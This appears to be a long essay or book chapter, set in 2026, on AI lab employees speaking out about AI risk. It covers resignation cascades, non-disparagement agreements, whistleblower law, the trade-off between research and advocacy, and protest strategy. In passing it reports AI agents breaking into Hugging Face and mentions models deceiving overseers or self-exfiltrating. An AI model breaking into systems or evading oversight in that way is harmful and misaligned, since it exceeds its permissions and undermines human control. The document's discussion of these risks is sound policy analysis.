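The volunteer's dilemma explains this case poorly, because many people had warned the public before Coxon, and when he did, others joined in rather than leaving it to him. Granovetter's model fits better, especially because Hubinger and Marks may have had a threshold of 1, meaning they would speak once one other person had. Researchers had resigned from AI labs with similar warnings before, but Nolan points out that this time important staff who were still at the company gave their support. One of Anthropic's safety researchers had left earlier in 2026 to take up poetry, warning that the world was in danger, and no comparable response followed.

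But people can also speak at the same time because they are reacting to the same event. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and nine sources told the New York Times that employees at three labs gathered afterwards to discuss what to do. Coxon said that the hack had increased his concern, and that leaving was mostly a gradual emotional process until something "kind of snapped". The hack may have lowered the threshold for speaking out for hundreds of people at once, so that almost any resignation in September would have had a similar effect. Coxon clearly prompted Hubinger's post, which names him. It's much harder to say that he prompted Kirsch, who wrote three days later, when the whole industry was discussing the subject.

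The cascade didn't reach the whole industry either. Three of the four current employees named above work on making AI safe, so the public would already have expected them to worry. More than 1,300 people had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July, but far fewer were ready to tell the public in their own words that AI might kill everyone. The dozen employees who described the private conversations to the New York Times did so anonymously. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for regulation, called the cascade "a bit of a dam break". He thought people had stayed quiet for so long because they feared seeming alarmist or extreme.

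Some employees tried to organise more permanently. On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants stronger safeguards and aims to help workers collectively hold a company to its safety commitments. She suggested that people considering leaving also ask how they could use their leverage if they stayed. Such an organisation might help with the threshold problem, since fifty people who will each speak only if forty-nine others do can agree to speak on the same day. A group chat could do this too, though some employees joked that they had lost count of their AI safety chats.

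### Coxon's autumn

According to Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, Coxon's first posts had more than 100 million views within days, and members of Congress from both parties called for action. He next made news partly because of his own money. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that at Stanford on 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked him why he still held shares in OpenAI. Coxon agreed that they were blood money but said, "I like money, bro". After a few days of ridicule, he promised to give everything he makes from the shares to AI safety organisations.

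On 13 November Coxon posted a slide from Anthropic's presentation to investors and said it had been an important reason he resigned. The slide shows a line rising from July 2024 to October 2026, which he read as evidence that Anthropic's training methods were becoming more efficient at an accelerating rate. He had left in September, so presumably he had seen an earlier version. The vertical axis has no numbers, and a footnote describes the points as internal approximations, for illustration only. Omar Khattab of MIT thought this made the chart meaningless, while a former Anthropic employee replied that the footnote was standard legal wording. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026), Coxon wished he could discuss the absolute figures but said he would respect his confidentiality agreement. The agreement therefore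 kept him from giving the public the numbers they would need to check his warning about the chart.

That post had over a million views, about a hundredth as many as his resignation. On 19 November Anthropic's shares began trading, and Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) notes that most of Coxon's former colleagues had just become multimillionaires. He was outside the company's headquarters with protesters who wanted a ban on AI that builds its own successors. He told AFP that only political action would slow the companies down and that he planned to work for a nonprofit, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

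The flotation could raise or lower his former colleagues' thresholds for speaking out. Someone with several million dollars can afford to resign, but while she still holds shares, a convincing warning from her would probably reduce their value. In late November, staff at both labs told reporters that they doubted their best models were safe to release, but they were still speaking anonymously.

### What leaving employees had to sign

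Until 2024 OpenAI had a more direct way to keep former employees quiet. It asked people who left to sign a *non-disparagement agreement*, a contract that forbade them to criticise the company. The agreement had no end date, and it also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement. He was risking nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The news site Vox reported on the agreements that May. OpenAI then said it would not take anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the promise they had signed. Kokotajlo kept his money, though he couldn't have known he would when he refused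 to sign.

The secrecy clause probably did more damage than the ban on criticism. If a former employee says nothing and her old colleagues don't know she has signed anything, they may conclude that she left satisfied and, in Granovetter's terms, count one fewer person who agrees with them. After one person refused to sign and a reporter wrote about it, everyone could see that OpenAI had bought some of the earlier silence. Journalists could also ask the next employee who left whether she had signed.

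Kokotajlo also signed the June 2024 letter to AI companies, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", along with twelve others. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports their argument that, while governments had no effective oversight of the companies, employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They were willing to use an anonymous internal channel first once a company had set up an adequate one, but wanted to be free to go to the public until then.

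All the signatories who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously. In July 2026, only about a quarter of the first "Pacing the Frontier" signatories withheld their names. That letter was milder, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, so the comparison doesn't prove that staff had become less afraid. It is consistent with the idea that people are more willing to use their names when doing so is less risky.

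Companies can also fire people. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders and most of her former colleagues can't tell who is right, so anyone at OpenAI who was thinking of objecting to something had to consider that she might have been fired for objecting.

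### Permission to speak

A more common restraint on employees is the press office, which decides who may give interviews. In 2025, a safety researcher at one frontier lab described how this works, drawing partly on experience and partly on guesses about how large companies behave. According to the researcher, staff with alarming opinions can still get permission to appear on a podcast if the company trusts them not to say anything that would produce an embarrassing headline. The press office often demands the right to edit the recording, and the host usually agrees because he wants to interview other people from the same lab.

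A researcher who says too much probably won't lose her job the first time, but she will stop getting permission to give interviews. She runs a real risk of dismissal only if she keeps giving them after the company has told her not to. Companies apparently treat a worried social media post as less serious than an unauthorised interview, which may be one reason so many of the September warnings appeared on X.

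As a result, the public mostly hears from researchers who have learned to be careful. They can discuss the risks, but tend to say "self-exfiltration" rather than "escaping from the data centre", because technical terms are harder for a reporter to turn into a story. A listener who hears two calm hours about safety techniques may reasonably conclude that the speaker thinks everything is under control. The researcher who described the system regretted this, but thought that research and influence inside the company were worth much more than candour on podcasts, and that any large company behaves this way.

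Critics outside the labs accept that employees normally stay quiet, but they don't think this silence is harmless. A soap company can reasonably expect its chemists to keep their politics out of interviews about soap. But AI companies cite their safety researchers when they explain why the public should let them continue. If those researchers think the whole race is reckless but can't say so, their presence misleads people. This criticism seems right when a researcher does hold that view. The consequences of speaking out also differ between labs. Hubinger kept his job at Anthropic after saying publicly that the company has no plan for controlling superintelligence.

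### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is the first American law written for AI workers who report risks. It took effect in January 2026 and forbids the largest developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These developers must also give staff a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company.

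The act covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments for narrowing who was eligible and weakening the safeguards. A pre-training researcher like Coxon would probably not qualify, although he may well see how fast capabilities are growing before the safety team does. The act also doesn't protect anyone who goes to the public instead of an official.

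European Union law protects a wider range of people and lets them speak to more audiences. Since August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, including those who go to the press if the authorities have failed to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger. But it covers only reports of lawbreaking. A researcher would be protected if she reported that her company had skipped a risk assessment the AI Act requires, but not if she warned that the whole industry is likely to end in disaster. Most researchers at frontier labs also work outside the EU, in California or London.

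The United States has no general federal law protecting whistleblowers at private companies. Federal protections mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of illegal acts. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if someone at OpenAI had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and told the government. Because of these gaps, it is unclear whether any law would have protected that person.

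Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would fill this gap. It would protect employees, former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one has broken a law. This is a much lower threshold than California's, which is 50 deaths. Employees would have six years to make a claim but, unlike people who report securities fraud, they wouldn't be able to get a share of any fine, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

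In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment adding nearly the same text to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, three weeks after Coxon's resignation, Grassley tried to get his own bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. His bill was still pending on 5 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the start of December Congress was still arguing over the contents of the defence bill, mostly about chip exports to China. Bills that haven't passed by early January expire with the old Congress, and Grassley would then have to start again under the Democrats, who won both chambers in November.

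Protecting AI whistleblowers hasn't been easy for states either. A Utah bill that would have given them a right to sue died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House objected to the whole bill, which also required safety plans and incident reports, so we can't infer much about its view of whistleblowers.

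Even Grassley's bill would have done little for Coxon. As introduced, it protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or the employer, but Coxon posted on X. Coxon also had no specific danger to report, only a judgement about where the industry was heading. No whistleblower law could make a press office approve an interview, or make another lab hire someone it regards as trouble. The bill would mainly help someone who wants to report a particular hazard to an official, which is different from warning the public.

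### Quiet because they disagree

These restraints keep some frightened people in the labs from speaking, judging by the messages from Anthropic. But many researchers stay quiet because they disagree with the people who speak. Only about a third of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed wanted slower AI development, and the others had no reason to call for a pause, with or without a non-disparagement agreement.

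Researchers can also disagree with a campaign while sharing its fears. One OpenAI employee thinks dangerous superintelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity, but that the chance it kills or disempowers us in the next few decades is tiny. He opposes a pause because people would lose the benefits of AI, and because computing power would accumulate in the meantime, making progress more sudden when the pause ended. He would support a ban limited to dangerous superintelligence. Others would like a worldwide halt in principle but think no government will agree to one, so they would rather ask for something achievable. Outsiders can't tell either kind of researcher from a colleague who is too scared to speak.

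One way to separate fear from disagreement is to see whether people speak up when doing so carries little risk. The July letter came close to such a test because it was mild and people could sign it anonymously with their employers' approval. Yet by Andrew Trask's rough estimate, only about one in ten of Anthropic's employees signed, and the share was much lower at OpenAI and Google. If fear of their employers were the main reason people stayed quiet, more should have signed. But the test is far from conclusive, because many employees may not have seen the letter before it came out, and some may have thought it too weak to be worth signing.

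Other researchers agree with the warnings but think they can do more good by working. Coxon may yet join them. He told the Stanford audience in November that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and nobody had convinced him otherwise. "Maybe I'll go back," he said.

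## Should some researchers warn while others carry on with research?

Jacob Coxon's doubt about leaving Anthropic raises a question for the whole field about who should warn the public. If people who are good at research should keep doing it, somebody else has to give the warnings, and researchers could plan for that instead of relying on whoever happens to resign.

### The case for specialists

Suppose Anna could write four useful papers a year or hold forty useful meetings with legislators, while Ben could write one paper or hold thirty meetings. Anna is better at both jobs, but she gains only ten meetings for each paper she gives up, while Ben gains thirty. If Anna writes and Ben goes to the meetings, they produce four papers and thirty meetings. If Anna held those thirty meetings herself, the two of them would finish only two papers. Economists would say that Ben has a *comparative advantage*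 in meetings. By the same reasoning, a brilliant speaker may still be the wrong person to send to Washington if she's even better in the laboratory. The reasoning also suggests that Geoffrey Hinton was a good person to send, since he was world-famous and, at 75, probably past his most productive years as a researcher.

A full-time lobbyist also improves with practice, because she gives the same short pitch hundreds of times and learns from legislators' faces which version works. She can justify paying for an office near the Capitol and a directory of congressional staff. Ten researchers who each spend a tenth of their time on lobbying together put in as many hours as she does, but none of them gets good at it.

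Specialisation may also protect the research. A scientist who tests models for dangerous abilities needs companies to give her access, and they have a reason to refuse if she also campaigns to shut them down. They might refuse even if the public would mostly still trust her, as the experiments on advocacy and trust suggest.

The cost is that specialists drift away from the evidence, as Hinton has. A professional lobbyist may never have been close to it.

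### Why models of scientific labour don't settle it

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how scientists should divide themselves between rival approaches to a problem. Suppose ten scientists can choose between an approach with an 80 per cent chance of working and one with a 20 per cent chance, and extra people add little to either. If they all pick the likelier approach, nobody tries the other, but the community would do better with somebody on both. Kitcher saw that ambition can fix this. If the people on a successful approach share the credit equally, then with eight on the first approach and two on the second, each can expect a tenth of the credit, and nobody gains by switching.

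In 2003 Michael Strevens used a similar model to defend the rule that nearly all the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first. Society gains almost nothing from a second discovery of the same thing, so a rule that doesn't reward it encourages researchers to divide themselves sensibly among projects.

The models stop working if we replace their two approaches with research and advocacy. Either of Kitcher's approaches could solve the problem alone, but an advocate needs findings to talk about. Making the same discovery a second time is nearly worthless, while a second scientist's warning still has value because legislators want to know how many experts agree. A foolish campaign can also make legislators less willing to listen to the next one, whereas a failed experiment in one laboratory doesn't spoil an experiment in another.

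Above all, advocacy lacks the reward that the models depend on. The ambitious scientists in Kitcher's model move to the neglected approach because they can earn credit there. A researcher who moves to advocacy gives up most of that credit. Universities hire people for their papers rather than for their meetings with congressional staff, and if a warning succeeds, the disaster doesn't happen and nobody can be sure who prevented it. We should therefore expect too few researchers to move.

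### Three or four researchers for every advocate

In the spring of 2025, an advocate in Washington tried to count the researchers and advocates in American AI governance, which deals with laws and policies for AI. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

He sorted people by the job titles on organisations' websites, with some help from LinkedIn. He counted policy analysts and fellows as researchers, and communications directors and government relations associates as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation mostly did. He left out people who work on the technical side of AI safety, government employees, most professors, and anyone who seemed to want no governance of AI.

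The count is rough because he made quick judgements about who belonged in the field. He hasn't published the list because some of the organisations on it prefer a low profile, so outsiders can check it only by asking him. He also had a stake in the result, since most of the field's large funders had turned down his own lobbying group and he expected its staff to need new jobs soon. But he seems to have tried not to exaggerate. He left out three research groups in Britain, whose 64 researchers would have raised the ratio to 4.8. He also left out his own group's ten staff, who would have lowered it to 3.1 if all of them had counted as advocates. When he allowed for researchers doing a little advocacy themselves, he still got nearly three to one.

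He thinks this is backwards. In his view, only governments can change AI companies' incentives, advocates persuade governments, and researchers help advocates. He compares advocates to builders and researchers to surveyors. A surveyor makes each builder slightly more productive, so she is useful to a thousand builders, but two builders would put up more houses if she learned carpentry, even if that took her six months.

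Much research helps advocates only indirectly. People who draft a bill help advocates directly, people who comment on somebody else's proposal help the drafters, and people who classify types of risk help the commentators. Any of these steps can fail, and there are fewer than sixty advocates to use the results, so he thinks most of this work reaches nobody who can act on it. He wants as many researchers as possible to become advocates. He asks the rest to choose topics closer to a specific law and, after four weeks on a paper, to spend a day getting it to someone with power.

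His best evidence comes from his own meetings. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. The following April, the district director for a member of Congress asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. These are one lobbyist's anecdotes, but in both cases someone just had to turn up and explain what was already known.

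### Testing the argument with a formula

An invented formula shows how much of his argument depends on its assumptions. Let *A* be the number of advocates and *R* the number of researchers, and suppose each researcher makes every advocate 1 per cent more effective. Then:

effect = *A* × (1 + 0.01*R*)

With his figures, one more advocate adds 1 + 0.01 × 202.5, or about 3.0, and one more researcher adds 0.01 × 55.75, or about 0.56. A researcher who became an advocate would therefore add more than five times as much. The best split of the same 258 people, about 179 advocates and 79 researchers, would nearly double the total effect.

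But the formula guarantees that sort of answer, because it assumes that researchers achieve nothing except by making advocates more effective. Even if each researcher made advocates 10 per cent more effective instead of 1 per cent, the best split would still have more advocates than researchers.

Suppose instead that advocates get in each other's way, since Congress has only 535 voting members, who can take only so many meetings. One way to model this is to replace *A* with its square root, which makes four times as many advocates only twice as effective. The best split is then about 119 advocates and 139 researchers. Under this assumption, advocates should no longer outnumber researchers, but there should still be many more advocates than in 2025.

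The answer changes more if research is also useful by itself. We can add to the original formula a direct contribution, *d*, from each researcher, on a scale where an advocate with no research behind her contributes 1. If *d* is 2, the best split has about 179 researchers and 79 advocates, the reverse of the original answer. If *d* is about 2.5, the actual split in 2025 was the best one. Nobody has measured *d* or the 1 per cent.

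All these formulas also assume that advocacy does good whichever policy it promotes. The Washington advocate thinks nearly any AI safety law would be better than the status quo, and so prefers many decent attempts to one perfect one. A law that requires companies to report accidents probably would be better. This is less clear for the federal bill that Anthropic reportedly drafted, which would have removed most state AI safety laws, so someone has to research whether a given bill would be an improvement.

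### Technical safety work

The direct contribution *d* is probably much larger for technical safety research than for policy papers, so the Washington advocate had good reason to leave technical researchers out of his count. If someone finds a reliable way to stop a model from deceiving its overseers, a lab can use it in the next training run without waiting for a law. Governments would also need such methods to end a pause safely.

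Some critics think the direct contribution of safety research could be negative. According to *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, labs can use this work to market themselves as safety-conscious and so avoid stricter rules. But a safety researcher at one frontier lab doubts that the labs would lose this advantage if people like him left. Much of the ordinary work of making a chatbot do what its users want could pass for safety research to a legislator, and most of the people who do it aren't worried about extinction and wouldn't resign.

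Whether a researcher should move to advocacy also depends on who would replace them. The AI news site Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, grew roughly twentyfold in three years, and that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. If a junior researcher leaves for advocacy, plenty of capable people would want her place. An experienced research leader is much harder to replace, partly because the newcomers need someone to train them. So the researchers who are easiest to replace are mostly unknown to the press. They might still make good lobbyists, since they don't need to be eminent scientists to explain basics, such as what a data centre is, to a congressional aide.

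### Can researchers leave the warning to others?

In 2025, two critics of the labs made a different demand, aimed at researchers who plan to stay in their jobs. Many people at the labs privately think the race to superintelligence is unacceptably dangerous and that the world would be better off banning it, at least for now. The critics wanted these people to say so in public. They also wanted influential staff to press their employer to let people speak without retaliation, and to tell the public if it refused. They argued that everyone else in the AI safety community should praise people who join a lab and speak out, and be deeply sceptical of the motives of people who join and say nothing.

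They weren't asking anyone to stop work. They compared the situation to a stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Someone who doubts the others therefore goes after a rabbit, even if everybody would prefer the stag. A hunter who says "I'd rather we all went for the stag" can keep chasing rabbits in the meantime. Similarly, an engineer could help her lab compete and still say she wants all the labs to stop together.

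The critics also distrusted the usual reason for staying quiet, that a discreet employee gains influence to use at the decisive moment. They thought the lab was more likely to change her. Each small compromise makes sense when she makes it, and a few years later she is defending a job she wouldn't have accepted at the start. They suggested that people considering such a job ask themselves how surprised they would be to end up regretting it or simply going along with the lab.

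The safety researcher who doubted that the labs would lose their cover disagreed with nearly all of this. He thought a ban might be good in theory but had no realistic chance of passing. If he called for one, he expected either to be ignored or to draw the attention of his managers, who might start to see safety staff as troublemakers. That would make it harder for him to get the company to adopt safer methods, which he considered the most useful part of his job. Hinton was already saying such things, and the researcher would have been shocked if more than fifty lab employees, out of thousands, joined in. Even if half the safety staff did, he thought the other half would disagree and outsiders would see only a confused argument. He preferred memos and internal discussions.

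One critic replied that legislators notice what lab employees leave out, as some elected officials had told him. He argued that people say "There are serious risks" when they want funding or want to beat a less careful rival, but that "Please stop everyone, including us" is hard to mistake for either. He thought that if even a dozen respected people at one lab said it, their colleagues and eventually their executives could find it easier to say too. He also worried that cheerful podcast interviews leave a false impression.

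The two disagreed less than this suggests, and the researcher regretted that impression too. The critic agreed that for someone without a public profile, arguing inside the company was probably better than posting online. They mostly disagreed about how much influence a discreet employee has. The researcher pointed out that a large company consists of many groups that barely talk to one another, so the strictness of its press officers is little evidence of whether its engineers will adopt a safer technique. Someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind sided with the critic. He had felt a vague fear of speaking publicly while he worked there, and in hindsight he often couldn't name anything specific he should have feared.

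Other people objected to the timing or to the pressure. One thought early demands for a pause might use up political goodwill that researchers will need later, when the evidence of danger is better and the extra time would be more useful. Another warned that a community that rewards alarming statements will get more of them, including insincere ones.

The July 2026 letter was a partial test of the guess about fifty people. More than 800 lab employees signed it by name on the first day, but they asked only for tools to control the pace of AI. The critics wanted much more, so the guess may still have been right about their demand. The letter may also have been a first step for some signatories. Coxon, Evan Hubinger, Julie Steele and Andreas Kirsch, who all appear in akrolsmir's copy of the list, said something much stronger six or seven weeks later.

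Connor Leahy of ControlAI had earlier made the accusation more harshly, writing with Gabe that people who hide their views to gain influence are "lying for personal gain", and that the "loudest silence" came from Paul Christiano. The charge of lying seems too harsh for someone who says only true things and avoids the subject, though it fits someone who gives a legislator reassurances she doesn't believe. Christiano's later career can support either side. His warning in November 2026 reached heads of government within days, and he might have had less influence if he had spent the previous years denouncing the labs. But if he had thought all along that the industry should slow down, the public could have used that information sooner.

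Much of this dispute is easier to resolve if we separate campaigning from telling people what you think. Campaigning takes years of practice and can be left to specialists, but only a researcher can give her own opinion, and doing so takes a few minutes. Hinton can explain why he thinks AI is dangerous, but he can't tell a legislator how many engineers at Google agree with him, which may be what the legislator most wants to know.

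She could find out from an anonymous survey, like the Chicago laboratory's 1945 poll on the atomic bomb. Each year, an outside organisation could ask the staff of every frontier lab whether they would support a coordinated slowdown, and publish the results by company. Staff could answer without risking their influence. The labs would have to cooperate, or the pollsters would need another way to reach a fair sample, and a percentage is less moving than a named person. But the survey would correct the false impression that worried the critics, without the drawbacks that worried the researcher.

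### Inside and outside strategies

Campaigners distinguish between two ways of changing an institution. People who follow an *inside strategy* work within it or talk privately to those who run it. People who follow an *outside strategy* put pressure on it through protests, boycotts, lawsuits or elections. The Franck committee of 1945 tried an inside strategy, and Linus Pauling tried an outside strategy with his petition.

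At first, people concerned with AI safety worked almost entirely inside labs, governments and think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits them with parts of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the testing requirements in the EU's AI Act, and the computing power that labs set aside for safety research. It also describes these gains as fragile, since President Trump cancelled the order and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act. Officials can quietly withdraw concessions they made in private, because few voters know about them.

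The two strategies can complement each other. In the animal welfare movement, some groups negotiate with meat companies over better conditions, while others break into farms at night to film the animals. A company may be more willing to work with the negotiators when it knows that other groups might expose it. But outside pressure can also backfire. Some opponents of a public campaign for a pause feared that labs would respond by putting their effort into appearing safe instead of making their systems safer.

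Whether an organisation puts warning the public before research can depend on how likely it thinks the research is to succeed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, spent most of its first two decades on the mathematics of making a superintelligence safe. In January 2024 it announced that policy and communication would now come before research, because it had concluded that safety research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time (in the formula above, that *d* was close to zero). Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, then wrote a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. In February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, and the next month Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. A researcher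 who thinks safety research is going well could accept all of MIRI's reasoning about strategy and still continue the research.

### What radicals do for moderates

A researcher who asks for licensing may worry about protesters who demand a total ban or block entrances. A movement's radicals can raise or lower support for its moderates, which sociologists call the *radical flank effect*. Radicals might make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or they might discredit everyone who shares their cause.

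*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, published in 2022 by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, describes two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and about another group in the same movement that was either moderate or radical. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, people saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more, even though its description was the same.

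The researchers also tested radical tactics and radical demands separately, and only the tactics had this effect. The experiments therefore don't support the argument campaigners often make that calling for a ban makes licensing look moderate, though it may still do so in a long political debate.

They also measured opinions just after people had read a short text that clearly distinguished the two groups. Real audiences may not make that distinction. And a benefit to the moderates doesn't mean the cause as a whole gains, since Feinberg and Willer found in earlier experiments that extreme protests reduce support for the movement that carries them out.

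There is less evidence from real protests. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer about Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactics, and the group declared that it had failed. But her organisation concluded from its research that the protests made insulation a much more prominent issue, after which moderate groups won some policy changes. How much the roadblocks contributed is uncertain, because we can't know what would have happened without them.

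AI had few radical activists until recently. In 2025 some activists went on hunger strike, one of them for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. He had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development and forbids its members to break the law. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally. But most people had never heard of PauseAI or knew how it differed from other groups, so the attack was at least as likely to damage the moderates' reputation as to improve it. That risk is probably smaller for a researcher the public already knows as a scientist.

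Moderates can make their contrast with radicals clearer by keeping their distance. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to run its public engagement. It parted ways with him little more than two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying on a podcast that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted his words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down once they understood the risk.

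### Does AI safety need a mass movement?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks people worried about catastrophic risks shouldn't try to build a popular movement. In his view, their main assets are the credibility of experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run movement could ruin both. To attract large numbers, it would have to take up whatever makes people angriest about AI, such as data centres in their neighbourhood or chatbots that harm children. Leicht expects the movement would then focus on those causes and stop talking about the risk of extinction. He also thinks a popular strategy "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". He admits the small circle of insiders has lost touch with everyone else, and says he has no solution.

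*Should AI safety be a mass movement?* makes a related case for talking to officials and experts first. A narrow audience is less likely to split along party lines, and persuading a few hundred people is quicker than persuading millions. Governments already deal with some rare dangers, such as asteroids and biological weapons, without the public demanding it. The paper accepts that some people may be better suited to addressing the public and should do so.

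The comparison with asteroids leaves out political opposition. No company makes money from asteroid impacts, so officials could track asteroids for decades without upsetting anyone powerful. The backers of Leading the Future, a network of political funds that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, claim to have raised $140 million. A scientist with a good argument but no voters behind her is in a weak position against that much money.

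Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will pass AI laws regardless, and that whoever has organised supporters will shape them. If the AI safety community stays out of politics, he said, lawmakers will leave its concerns out. Sherman argues that people already feel AI companies are treating them unfairly, and that worries about jobs and children lead to the same conclusion. He wants ordinary people to carry the message into their own communities, rather than "strangers from a foreign land speaking a different language".

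In a 2025 survey by Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Leicht can cite this as evidence that a movement led by public concern would put extinction last, and McCoy can cite it as evidence that the cause needs allies to get any law passed. They may both be right, in which case a mass movement could be necessary for strong laws and still produce laws about something else. That risk seems smaller for measures that address several worries at once, such as independent audits, which could check a company's protections for children as well as its tests for loss of control. A ban on new data centres might slow AI down for a while, but it is not what someone trying to make AI safe would design.

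Ignorance may be a bigger obstacle than opposition. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, says that most people and most policymakers have never heard of the risk of extinction from superintelligence. He thinks AI policy organisations worry too much about respectability because they assume everyone has heard the argument and needs careful persuading. Alfour designed ControlAI's programme of contacting legislators directly, so he is defending his own method. He was also writing five months before the attack on Hugging Face put the subject on front pages. But if he is even partly right, the field needs many competent messengers more than a few eloquent ones, and most of them don't have to be researchers.

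Protests haven't drawn those numbers so far. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came to the San Francisco protest where Soares spoke, though many people in the city have opinions about AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has said that those who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK is encouraged by the campaign against the British slave trade, in which former slaves, lawyers, clergymen and members of Parliament combined lobbying with a growing popular movement. They got the trade abolished even though it was deeply embedded in the economy, but this took twenty years, from the founding of their committee in 1787 to the act of 1807. Parliament took nearly thirty more to abolish slavery itself in most of the empire. Campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years are trying to do something similar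 in far less time.

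## When is an insider's warning good evidence?

Most people who hear a warning about AI can't check it, so they have to judge the person who gives it. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and said the labs were gambling with everyone's lives, a listener could ask whether he was sincere, well informed and right. These questions can have different answers. A researcher who is sincerely frightened may know very little about the danger, or may know a lot and still be mistaken. A company that exaggerates its fears to impress investors could happen to be right.

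### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found that in cheap talk, a speaker who knows more than the listener but wants something different will reveal only the rough range in which the truth lies.

Suppose the danger from AI is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the government wants its level of caution to match the danger. A researcher knows the number, but always wants 10 points more caution than the government does. The government can't trust an exact figure from him, because he would gain by inflating it. The most he can credibly convey is whether the danger is below or above 30. The government responds to "low" with 15 points of caution and to "high" with 65, the midpoints of the two ranges.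 If the danger is exactly 30, he wants 40 points of caution, which is equally far from both responses. Below 30 he prefers the response to "low", and above 30 he prefers the response to "high", so he gains nothing by lying. If he wanted 25 or more extra points of caution, he couldn't credibly convey anything.

According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, cheap talk can convey everything the speaker knows when both sides want exactly the same thing, and nothing when their interests are completely opposed. AI researchers and the public both want to survive, so a researcher's unsupported word is some evidence. But the two groups may disagree about how much progress to give up for safety, and some researchers have money at stake.

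### Costly signals and surprising advice

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence asked how employers could identify able workers when every applicant claims to be able. He showed that a degree can be evidence of ability even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that less able people find it harder to get. Similarly, a *costly signal* of sincerity is an act, such as resigning from a very well-paid job, that requires a sacrifice an insincere person would be unlikely to make.

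A columnist in Fortune (2026) thought Coxon's forfeited shares protected him from the charge of preaching for profit, but also thought his warning gave little detail. Both points are fair. A sacrifice is evidence that someone believes what they say, but people have given up far more than shares for false beliefs. The sacrifice may also be smaller than it looks if the person gains fame or a new career.

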